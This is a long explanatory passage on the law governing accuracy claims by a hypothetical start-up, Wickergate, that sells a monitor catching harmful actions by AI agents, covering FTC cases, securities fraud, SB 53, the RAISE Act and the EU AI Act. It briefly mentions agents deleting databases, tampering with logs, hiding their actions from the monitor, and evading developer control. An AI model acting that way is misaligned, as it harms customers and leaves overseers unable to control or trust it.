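Workado could have tested the claim at almost no cost by generating 100 marketing texts with AI and running them through the tool. The tool would have recognised about 53 of them. A tool that is right 98% of the time has virtually no chance of scoring that low.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (August 2025) forbids it to make claims about how well its detectors work unless they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them, both when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. The company must keep the records behind any such evidence, and the order's list would serve any company as a plan for its own test file:

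- the test plan, and the reasons for the chosen method and measure
- the test data, where they came from and why they suit the expected use
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- every statistical analysis, including preliminary ones
- anything that contradicts the claim, including customers' complaints

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, replying that such tests can form part of a company's evidence but that the order was already adequate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order as issued does not include this duty, but Wickergate could easily adopt the practice.

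### What to publish

The model card is one of three main kinds of document AI companies use for this information. It briefly describes a trained model, including its intended uses, training data, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A model card should contain separate results for different kinds of text, like those the Norwegian students reported. If Workado had copied the students' results onto its website, customers would have seen the 74.5%.

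A system card covers the whole product, including any filters, instructions and human review around the model. Large developers publish long ones with their major releases. Wickergate's customers need a system card more than a model card, because the rented model is only one part of the monitor.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. The writer divides one overall claim into smaller ones that must all hold. Wickergate's overall claim might be that the monitor stops most harmful actions on a customer's servers. To stop an action, the monitor must see it, flag it in time and block it. If the monitor sees 95% of harmful actions, flags 84% of those (the figure on Wickergate's home page) and blocks 98% of the ones it flags, it stops about 78% of all harmful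 actions (0.95 × 0.84 × 0.98).

A company with twelve staff can afford to make the statement about version 2.3, though it can't produce a system card like a large developer's. Writing 200 cases at half an hour each takes 100 hours, and having two people judge each case for five minutes adds 33. Running the test, checking the false alarms and writing up the results might take another 50. The total is about 180 hours, or $34,000 at what Wickergate spends on a researcher, which is less than 1% of its yearly costs. A one-page safety case would take a few more days, mostly to find out how many actions never reach the monitor.

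Many documents leave out what a buyer most needs. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that the training section was filled in most often, while the evaluation and limitations sections were among those filled in least often. Most of those cards describe freely shared models, whose makers may have little reason to write more. Large commercial developers also leave gaps, averaging about 40 out of 100 for disclosure in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile. The 2024 average was 58, but the questions changed between the two years. Published scores often lack error ranges, and Lee and colleagues write that evaluations with AI graders typically report only a single figure.

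### When to correct a claim

Wickergate should decide in advance what would make it withdraw or retest a figure. The most common reason is a new release. If the release is less sensitive, the old miss rate no longer describes the product. A new version of the rented model has the same effect, and Wickergate may not notice unless it asks its supplier to announce changes. It also needs to retest if customers start using the tool in a new setting or if somebody finds a mistake in the grading.

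Real incidents can also contradict a claim. Suppose eight customers investigate every incident for two months, and each customer's agents attempt two harmful actions a month. The customers find 32 harmful actions, 12 of which the monitor missed. If the true miss rate were 21%, the highest that Wickergate's statement allows for, the monitor would miss 12 or more of the 32 only 2.4% of the time. Customers will probably have overlooked some misses, so the true rate is probably higher than these counts suggest. With results like these, the company should withdraw the figure while it looks for the cause.

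The FTC's order includes a letter that Workado had to email to its customers. It tells them that the company claimed 98% accuracy, that the FTC found no proof and that the claim has stopped. It doesn't give them a better figure, so a customer who had relied on the 98% would not learn about the 53%. Wickergate's letter should be more useful:

> We used to state that our monitor catches 99% of harmful actions. That figure was wrong because we had counted 14 alarms that came after the harm and dropped 6 missed cases from the test. The monitor flags about 84% of harmful actions in time, and the true figure could be as low as 79%. If you stopped reviewing your agents' work because of the 99% figure, we recommend that you resume. You can cancel your contract and get a refund for the unused months.

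The company should send the letter to investors as well as customers, and keep the old figure on its website beside the new one, with the date of the change. Promising refunds in advance makes a correction more expensive, which gives founders a stronger reason to check the figure before they publish it.

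## What a company must tell investors

If Wickergate put its 99% figure in the pitch that raised the $6 million, no government official would have read the pitch before the investors paid. In the United States, a company that sells shares must generally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the share markets, and give buyers a prospectus, a long document describing the business and its risks. Start-ups usually avoid this by selling under an exemption called Regulation D, mainly to professional funds and to people who earn over $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million besides their home. The company generally has to file only a short notice, Form D, and Nisli notes that the SEC does not routinely review the company's fundraising material.

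The exemption doesn't cover fraud. The main fraud rules, Section 17(a) of the Securities Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, apply to a private sale to three venture funds just as they do to a sale on a stock exchange.

### How a sentence becomes fraud

A false statement breaks these rules only if it is material to a reasonable investor. Wickergate's investors would care about the difference between catch rates of 99% and 84%, but probably not between 99% and 98.6%. Nisli points out that the line is unclear when a founder exaggerates instead of inventing something.

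A few incidents can be material even if they aren't statistically significant. Matrixx Initiatives, which sold the cold remedy Zicam, gave investors optimistic forecasts after learning that some users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. In 2011 the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the test for materiality and let the investors' lawsuit continue. By the same reasoning, a founder who tells investors that the monitor keeps databases safe can't leave out two deleted databases just because there were only two.

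A true statement can also be fraudulent if it is a half-truth. Wickergate could correctly write that its monitor "flagged 192 of 200 harmful actions". But 14 of those alarms came after the harm, and most readers would assume that an alarm comes in time to prevent it.

Saying nothing is usually lawful. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders sued a company that stored fuel oil because its reports didn't mention that a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened its business. The Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the fact. Shareholders have to identify something the company said that the omission made misleading. The Court's example of such an omission was a child who ate a whole cake and told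 his parents he had dessert. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules against listed companies, and the Court left open whether silence could violate other parts of Rule 10b-5.

Wickergate has not tested its monitor on agents that hide their actions. The founders needn't mention this in a pitch that covers only ordinary deletions, leaked passwords and tampered logs. But if they write that the monitor "protects companies from deceptive AI", it would be misleading not to say that it hasn't been tested on such agents. The duty is stricter if the company buys shares back from its staff, because it must then disclose the material facts it knows or not trade.

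Courts also excuse statements that are too vague for anyone to rely on, such as "We take safety seriously." Lawyers call these puffery. A company usually can't use this defense when it gives a number. Massey Energy, a listed coal company, reported an injury rate better than its industry's average. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders sued over its safety claims, and a federal judge let the case proceed in 2012. The company that had bought Massey later settled, so no jury decided whether the claims were fraudulent.

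A claim that begins with "we believe" can still mislead investors. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be misleading if the speaker lacks the kind of basis investors would expect. For example, "We believe our monitor is the most reliable on the market" suggests that Wickergate has compared it with other monitors. The Omnicare case involved a registered share sale, but lower courts have applied its reasoning more widely.

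Liability also depends on the founder's state of mind. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor or the SEC must prove that the founder knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. For example, in its complaint against the founder of the shopping app Nate, the SEC (2025) alleges that he "knew or recklessly disregarded" the truth. Under parts of Section 17(a), the SEC has to prove only negligence. Prosecutors must prove that the founder broke the law wilfully.

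Wickergate's chief executive was careless if she repeated the 99% figure without asking where it came from, and probably at least reckless if an engineer had emailed her about the late alarms the day before. Test records like those the FTC ordered Workado to keep would therefore help an honest founder show what she believed and why. They would also help prosecutors convict a founder who was dishonest.

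### Raising money from the public

A company can also sell shares online to people who are not wealthy, under a separate US exemption for crowdfunding. Since 2021 the limit has been $5 million in 12 months, so Wickergate's $6 million round would be too large. The company must sell through a broker or website registered with the SEC, and file a form with the SEC describing its business, owners, risks, finances and planned use of the money. It must then usually report every year.

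Liability is stricter too. A buyer who sues over a material misstatement doesn't have to prove that the founders knew about it. To avoid liability, the company must prove that it didn't know and couldn't have known even with reasonable care, and its directors and senior officers face the same rule. Buyers can also sue if the company left out a material fact that the form required, even if the omission would be lawful in a private pitch. A crowdfunded Wickergate would have to describe its planned research spending in the form, but in a private sale it could leave the research out.

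### The rules in the UK and the EU

British and European founders can also usually raise a seed round without a prospectus.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sales without a prospectus | Sales to professional investors, to fewer than 150 other people, or of up to £5 million in total; larger public sales can go through a regulated platform | Sales to professional investors, to fewer than 150 other people per country, or of less than €12 million in total (€5 million in countries that choose the lower limit) |
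| Pitches | An authorised firm must approve them unless an exemption applies, such as the one for professional investors | Mostly national rules; crowdfunding platforms must supply a short information sheet |
| False statements | A crime if the speaker knows the statement is misleading or is reckless about it | Mostly national law for companies that are not listed |
| Silence | A crime if someone dishonestly conceals material facts to induce an investment | Depends on the country; in crowdfunding, investors can sue over key facts missing from the sheet |

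English law is tougher than American law in one way on founders who are honest but careless. An investor who relied on a false statement when buying shares from a company can claim damages unless the company proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. If Wickergate were English, its founders would have to explain why it was reasonable to trust their engineers when nobody had defined a harmful action.

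### Nate, Joonko and iLearningEngines

Nate promised that its app would use AI to complete online purchases. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC alleges that Nate's founder raised over $42 million by misleading investors about that technology. According to the complaint, Saniger told one investor that the app completed more than 90% of purchases without human help. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) summarises the complaint as alleging that the true rate was "essentially zero" and that he had engineers stand by to complete test purchases during demonstrations.

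*The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports allegations that contractors in the Philippines, and later in Romania, placed the orders by hand. Saniger is also accused of restricting access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate, and of prioritizing investors' orders so that the app seemed to work smoothly.

These remain allegations. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025). Pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the court set a status conference for 5 November. The SEC's civil case has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. Quinn Emanuel calls Saniger's case the first over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. It may show how a court treats such claims when the defendant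 contests the case.

Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, which sold AI software for hiring a more diverse workforce, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in September 2026 (The Times of Israel, *Israeli behind diversity start-up Joonko pleads guilty in US to defrauding investors*). She had sent investors false financial statements, exaggerated the number of customers and claimed that they included some of the world's largest companies. A judge has not yet sentenced her.

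One investor became suspicious because Joonko's customer service team was not growing as fast as its reported sales, according to Globes. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud* (2024) that Raz then emailed the investor a forged bank statement in April 2023, showing an average balance of over $5 million, millions more than the company had. Five days later, she allegedly sent purchase orders, many of them fictitious and with forged signatures.

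Raz's plea doesn't settle everything in the SEC's separate case. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, the SEC alleges, among other things, that she told an investor the company had earned $1.84 million in 2021 when it had earned no more than $100,000, and that the product couldn't do the automatic matching she described. The criminal charges concerned customers and revenue, so no court has ruled on whether Joonko's AI worked as she claimed.

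In April 2026 a court unsealed a ten-count indictment of the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, a listed company that sold AI software for training and education. Prosecutors allege that at least 90% of its reported 2023 revenue of $421 million was fabricated (Stempel, Reuters, *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud*). Employees and their relatives allegedly signed contracts while posing as executives of customers (News India Times, *Former Chief Executive Officer and Chief Financial Officer of Nasdaq-Listed Company Charged*). The company allegedly sent investors' and lenders' money to these customers and booked it as revenue when it came back.

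The two men have been charged but not convicted. The most serious charge, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, carries up to life in prison. Prosecutors presented the case as a fraud that exploited the AI boom, but Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) notes that the charged conduct did not concern AI.

Fake revenue and customers are easier to prove than exaggerated technology, because an investigator can check a claimed bank balance against the bank's records or call a supposed customer. The founder of Kalder, a technology start-up, also pleaded guilty after lying to venture investors about revenue and business partners, according to *Kalder CEO Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud*, from the same prosecutors as the Joonko case.

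### When the claim is about safety

None of these cases was about a start-up's claim to be safe. The closest ones Quinn Emanuel describes involve medical devices. The SEC alleged that Theranos raised more than $700 million by claiming that its machine could run a broad range of blood tests, when it could run only a few. It also alleged that the chief executive of Stimwave, which made nerve stimulators, raised about $41 million for a device with one implanted part that was a non-functioning piece of plastic. Patients could have been harmed in both cases, but the SEC's charges were based on what the founders had told investors about the technology.

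Kubient's claims were closer to Wickergate's because Kubient sold a detection tool, AI software meant to spot fake views of online advertisements. The SEC alleged that the company told investors the tool prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, although it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to related criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day. But prosecutors described the crime as accounting fraud, so his plea is weaker evidence about claims for the tool.

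In August 2026, a California jury also found that founder Japheth Dillman had deceived investors by claiming that his company's automatic trading platform was up and running, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. *Convicted Block Bits Crypto Founder Seeks Fraud Acquittal* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that he has since asked the judge for an acquittal or a new trial.

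The fraud rules treat claims about safety no differently from claims about speed or revenue, so a false miss rate should count as much as a false automation rate. But fraud involving a miss rate would be harder to prove. Records can show whether a person or a machine completed each of Nate's orders, whereas Wickergate's founders could argue that a late alarm still counts as a catch. Prosecutors would need evidence that the founders knew investors would understand the figure differently, such as an email about how bad the earlier count looked.

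Publishing a number is dangerous mainly when someone in the company knows it is wrong. A founder who honestly reports a rate of 84%, with the method and the range, has not committed fraud if the true rate proves to be 79%. Founders therefore have less reason to withhold numbers than they might think, although a precise miss rate can turn out to be wrong and nobody can prove "we take safety seriously" false.

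Nisli warns that fraud in private fundraising may go unnoticed unless an investor or whistleblower comes forward. Somebody at a small company usually does know about it, and at Wickergate the whistleblower could be an engineer who ran the tests. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties over $1 million.

### Promising to spend the money on research

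A promise to investors can misrepresent what the founders intend to do. In a 2001 case, the Hong Kong company Wharf had sold an option to buy shares while secretly intending never to honour it, and the US Supreme Court held that this was securities fraud. Wickergate's founders would be in the same position if they promised investors $2.25 million of safety research over 18 months while privately budgeting to dismiss the researchers after six months. If they meant the promise and later changed their minds, they might have broken a contract, but they would not have committed fraud by making it.

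Prosecutors bring cases over how founders use investors' money. *Defense Company CEO Pleads Guilty To Conspiracy To Defraud Investors And Creditors* reports that a start-up's chief executive pleaded guilty in a scheme that included lies about the use of investor funds. In *Former New York City Real Estate Developer Pleads Guilty To Defrauding Investors*, the developer stole more than $13 million of investors' money meant for building projects.

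A founder who moves money from researchers to salespeople has not stolen anything, and investors may even gain, because cutting research makes Wickergate's cash last longer. An investor suing for damages under Rule 10b-5 must show a financial loss, which would be hard in that case.

Prosecutors may not need to show that investors lost money to prove fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won public work in Pennsylvania partly by promising to buy its paint from a disadvantaged business. It used a company that only passed along the paperwork, but it did the painting to the state's satisfaction. The Supreme Court upheld the wire fraud conviction because someone who obtains money through a material lie can be guilty without intending to cause a financial loss. A founder who raised money by lying about safety research would be in a similar position, because the promise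 also served a social purpose and the investors might still get a valuable company.

The lie would still have to be material, and $2.25 million, or 37.5% of the money raised, is hard to dismiss as a detail. Even investors who would have preferred that the company spend nothing on research would need the true figure to predict its costs. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if an investor had asked about the research before paying, or if a fund had invested because of it.

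The founders also make a new statement every time they raise money. If they cut the research in the first year but leave the old promise in the next pitch, they can no longer say they meant it. The same rules can apply if a public benefit corporation gives a false figure for safety spending in the statement it sends its shareholders.

### Five sentences from Wickergate's pitch

No court has ruled on sentences quite like these, so the verdicts are predictions from the US rules.

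| Sentence in the pitch | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We want every company to be able to trust its AI agents." | Safe | It states an aim and contains nothing that an investor could check or rely on. |
| "In our September test, the monitor flagged 178 of 200 planted harmful actions in time. For customers' real incidents, we estimate 84%." | Safe | Both figures match the test records, and the founders include the less flattering one. |
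| "No customer has lost a database while using our monitor." | Risky | The founders know only about losses that customers noticed and reported. |
| "We will spend $2.25 million of this round on safety research." | Risky | It is lawful if the founders mean it, and fraudulent if they already plan to cut the research. |
| "Our monitor catches 99% of harmful actions, even when an agent tries to hide them." | Likely unlawful | The founders know that the test found 178 of 200, and that nobody tested agents that hide their actions. |

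The founders can fix the sentence about databases by writing "no customer has told us of a lost database, but we have not asked them to check". This is less impressive, but it lets an investor judge how strong the evidence is.

The research promise is harder to fix. Changing it to "We plan to spend $2.25 million on safety research, but the board may change this" would lower the legal risk, but investors and researchers would then know that the money isn't secure. If the founders want to keep the firmer wording, they can attach the 18-month budget and put the money in the account that needs the mission director's signature. Both steps would be evidence that they meant the promise.

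Weeks can pass between the pitch and the payment. If Wickergate's engineers meanwhile discover that a figure in the pitch is wrong, the founders have to correct it before the investors pay, even if they believed it when they gave it. Investors might then lower their offer or withdraw. If the founders wait until the money has arrived, they will have sold shares on a figure they knew was false.

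## What a company must tell customers and regulators

An investor who sues over Wickergate's 99% figure under Rule 10b-5 must prove that the founders knew it was false or were reckless about it. The FTC doesn't have to prove either when the same figure misleads customers. The law it enforces covers companies of every size and mostly lets them choose what to claim, as long as the claims are true and supported. Newer AI laws require specific disclosures, but many of them apply only to companies far larger than Wickergate.

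### Evidence before advertising

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them, and leaving something out can also mislead. The consumer protection lawyer DiResta (2026) points out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a practice can be unfair without any false statement. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. He suggests that releasing an AI system without reasonable testing could meet this test.

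A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it, as Arnold & Porter's *How Brands Can Build FTC Compliance Into AI Marketing Campaigns* (2026) explains. If Wickergate had put its 84% figure on the home page in June and run the test in September, the claim would have been unlawful for three months, even though the test confirmed it.

The FTC has no fixed standard for how much evidence an advertising claim needs. Since the 1980s it has weighed the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A customer who believes a monitor's catch rate may stop reviewing what its agents do, so the harm from a false figure is large. The test of 200 actions cost about $34,000, so Wickergate could hardly argue that evidence was too expensive. A company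 that mentions evidence in an advertisement must also have at least that evidence, so it can't advertise "independent tests" if it ran the tests itself.

Wickergate has these duties even if it sells only to businesses. According to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), many of the FTC's recent AI cases concern claims made to other businesses, and the same standards apply to them. The FTC has also charged suppliers that gave misleading sales material to the companies that used it. If a consultant resold the monitor with Wickergate's slides, Wickergate could be liable for the 99% claim on them.

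A first violation of Section 5 rarely brings a fine. The FTC usually issues an order that lasts 20 years, and each later violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money in court, but the FTC can still seek money from a company that broke a more specific rule, such as the one on telemarketing.

### What the FTC goes after

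The closest case to Wickergate's is Evolv, which sold AI scanners to schools to detect weapons. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In one school, a student had carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. The settlement required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv was effectively selling a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate, and customers had no good way to measure either before they bought.

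The same year, the FTC accused IntelliVision of having no evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. TechFreedom (2026), a technology law think tank, lists both cases as applications of settled law, along with the case of Workado, which advertised an accuracy figure it had never tested.

The two cases the FTC resolved in early 2026 were cruder. Growth Cave told people that its AI software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course business. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and write messages by hand. The orders proposed in January would bar the defendants from falsely claiming that a product will use AI to raise its profitability, effectiveness or efficiency.

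Air AI sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC alleged that the company also promised buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days, and CFO Dive reports that customers paid roughly $19 million. The March 2026 settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They owe $50,000, about a quarter of 1% of what customers paid. The FTC could seek money because it alleged breaches of its telemarketing and business-opportunity rules as well as Section 5.

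In December 2025, meanwhile, the FTC set aside an order that rested on what customers might do with a tool. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce product reviews, and in 2024 it had agreed to the order, which barred it from offering a review-writing service. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), also by DiResta, gives the reasons. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive reviews itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that the company had reason to know users would break the law with it. The FTC concluded that an order without a real violation behind it burdened innovation for no benefit.

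Someone could misuse Wickergate's monitor too, for example by studying which commands it fails to flag. After Rytr, that possibility alone is unlikely to get the company into trouble, but its advertising still could.

In practice, the FTC is probably not very likely to act against a small company over its AI marketing. Mondaq's *FTC Enforcement Priorities And NAD Updates* (2026) reports that the agency's consumer bureau is concentrating on fraud, particularly by people who impersonate government bodies and businesses. Counts of AI cases vary with the definition. DLA Piper found three cases over AI marketing filed between April 2025 and early February 2026, while Mondaq counts more than a dozen associated with AI washing in 2025. Both counts are small for an industry whose claims the FTC's chairman has called "not infrequently" wildly inaccurate. The FTC has also opened an inquiry into large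 developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an anonymous source cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

### The proposal on steering answers

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI systems that pursue aims their users don't know about. It argues that because companies market these systems as tools for getting accurate answers, a company deceives customers if it secretly designs one to favour something else, such as an ideology. This could include changes made to comply with a state law (Inside Privacy, 2026). The FTC's example is a Colorado law that may make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use the system. The FTC (2026) suggests that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

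An honest mistake such as a hallucination isn't a violation in itself, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that misstating how often a system hallucinates could still be deceptive. That is ordinary Section 5 law, and it would apply to Wickergate's statements about its miss rate with or without the proposal.

The FTC's policy statement isn't final. Comments closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported afterwards that the agency had given no date for a final version. None seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would bind nobody directly, because a policy statement is the weakest of the FTC's tools, as BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) points out. BCLP adds that all but one of the statement's examples are hypothetical. PYMNTS objects that AI systems give varying answers to the same question and the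 FTC has no test for telling an honest error from a deliberate one. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the whole proposal withdrawn, calling it an attempt to exceed the powers Congress granted.

Its reasoning does apply to an awkward case at Wickergate, though. Suppose the company makes the monitor less sensitive to please customers who complain about false alarms, and the miss rate triples. A buyer who assumes the monitor is set to catch as much as it can would be wrong because of a design decision. The proposal's remedy is a disclosure prominent enough to change what customers expect, so fine print wouldn't be enough. One sentence in the settings menu would be: "This setting halves false alarms and misses about three times as many harmful actions."

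### States, competitors, Europe and Britain

Every US state has its own consumer protection law. Many resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, but DiResta notes that some go further and that many let customers sue, which the FTC Act doesn't. State attorneys general also enforce these laws, as Texas did against Pieces Technologies over its claims about hallucination rates.

Competitors probably read a small company's claims more closely than anyone else does. A rival that loses sales to Wickergate's 99% claim can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. It can also complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements but can't force companies to comply. The division has recently reviewed numerical claims and the methods behind them, according to Mondaq.

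European Union law forbids misleading marketing to consumers and lets authorities demand proof of factual claims. A separate directive covers misleading advertising to businesses and leaves more to national governments. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. That power doesn't protect business buyers, but misleading advertising to businesses is a criminal offence under older regulations. UK advertising rules, like American law, require marketers to have evidence for their claims before publishing them.

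### State laws for the largest models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law on disclosure by AI developers. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) counts towards this total. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is covered only if its own computing exceeds the threshold. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

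Under California's frontier model law, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks and, about every three months, send the state a summary of any risks from using their models internally. Companies that already publish this information in system cards don't need a separate document, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

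Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a listed kind of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of the developer or user. An incident such as the deletion of a customer database therefore won't usually meet the definition.

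The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Legislators added an exemption for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly (2025).

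SB 53's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk also covers companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but the bill sets no fine for them. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes fines for a *large* frontier developer that makes a forbidden statement, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. Section 5 and the state's general consumer law still apply to smaller companies.

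The size test is also based on revenue, not investment. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing, would not be a large frontier developer no matter how much computing power it used. Because it hasn't released a model, it wouldn't have to produce the short report either. It would have to report serious incidents to the state if it has trained a model above the threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

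New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble SB 53. Its main duties also fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also targets the largest developers.

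A small developer is therefore exempt from the published framework, the risk assessments, the regular summaries to the state and the fines. The usual defence is that the paperwork would cost a small company proportionally more and that its models are less dangerous. The claim about danger depends on dangerous models remaining expensive to train, and it may not hold for a well-funded laboratory with no sales. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the law would lapse if Congress overrode state AI legislation.

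### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates mainly by use, so it can reach a company of any size that sells in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest disclosure duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to select job applicants, mark exams or judge creditworthiness. The developer of a high-risk system must give its business customers instructions that state:

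- what the system is for, and how people should supervise it
- how accurate it is, by which measure, and how the developer tested it
- known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks to health, safety or basic rights

Wickergate's statement about version 2.3 already contains most of this, though it would need more on supervision. The duty was to begin in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

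Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video, unless it can do only a narrow task. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

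EU relief for small companies mostly lowers their costs. A company with fewer than 250 staff can use simplified technical documentation and gets priority access to official test programmes, and the Omnibus extended some of this help to somewhat larger firms. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A start-up with €1 million in turnover therefore risks at most €30,000. The small company must still disclose the accuracy figures, whereas California removed most of the disclosure duty for small companies.

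### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who is covered | What to disclose | To whom | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC Act, Section 5 | Almost any company, including one that sells only to businesses | No fixed list; claims must be true and backed by evidence held beforehand | Customers; the FTC if it asks for the evidence | In force | Usually an order, then over $50,000 for each breach of it |
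| EU and UK: misleading marketing | Any company; rules differ for consumers and business buyers | No fixed list; claims must not mislead | Customers; authorities can demand proof | In force | UK: up to 10% of turnover for misleading consumers; EU: varies by country |
| California: SB 53, all frontier developers | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Short report on each new model; critical safety incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | No fine set for companies under $500 million in revenue |
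| California: SB 53, large frontier developers | As above, with revenue over $500 million | Also a risk framework, risk assessments and summaries of internal risks | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Risk framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; the state | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
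| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer of any size | Instructions, accuracy figures and known limits | Business customers | December 2027 or August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (the lower figure for small companies) |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer of any size; roughly over 10²³ operations | Technical documentation; summary of training data | The EU's AI Office; companies building on the model; the public | August 2025 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

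### Wickergate with a rented model

Wickergate's monitor runs on a model that a large developer trained, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties on general-purpose models don't apply to it. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers only a developer's own models, so Wickergate would not break that law by falsely claiming that its monitor would stop a customer's model from carrying out a catastrophic cyberattack.

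Advertising the 99% figure would break Section 5 of the FTC Act, the law that matters most to Wickergate for now. The founders should save and date the test records before the 84% figure goes online, and give salespeople and resellers the same wording as the website. They should also collect the old slides that still show 99%, because every new use of that figure is another misleading claim. None of this requires Wickergate to publish its false-alarm rate. But a page that says the product "flags about 84% of harmful actions" might mislead by omission if the customer will get 1,000 false alarms a month, and adding the 1% false-alarm rate is an easy way to avoid that risk.

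The EU's list of high-risk AI systems includes those intended to monitor and evaluate employees, but not tools that monitor software agents. A founder could extend an agent monitor to employees in an afternoon without noticing that the change had legal consequences. If Wickergate agreed to offer, as a feature, scoring of a customer's human programmers, it would have to provide full instructions and accuracy figures from December 2027, and it has never tested its monitor on people.

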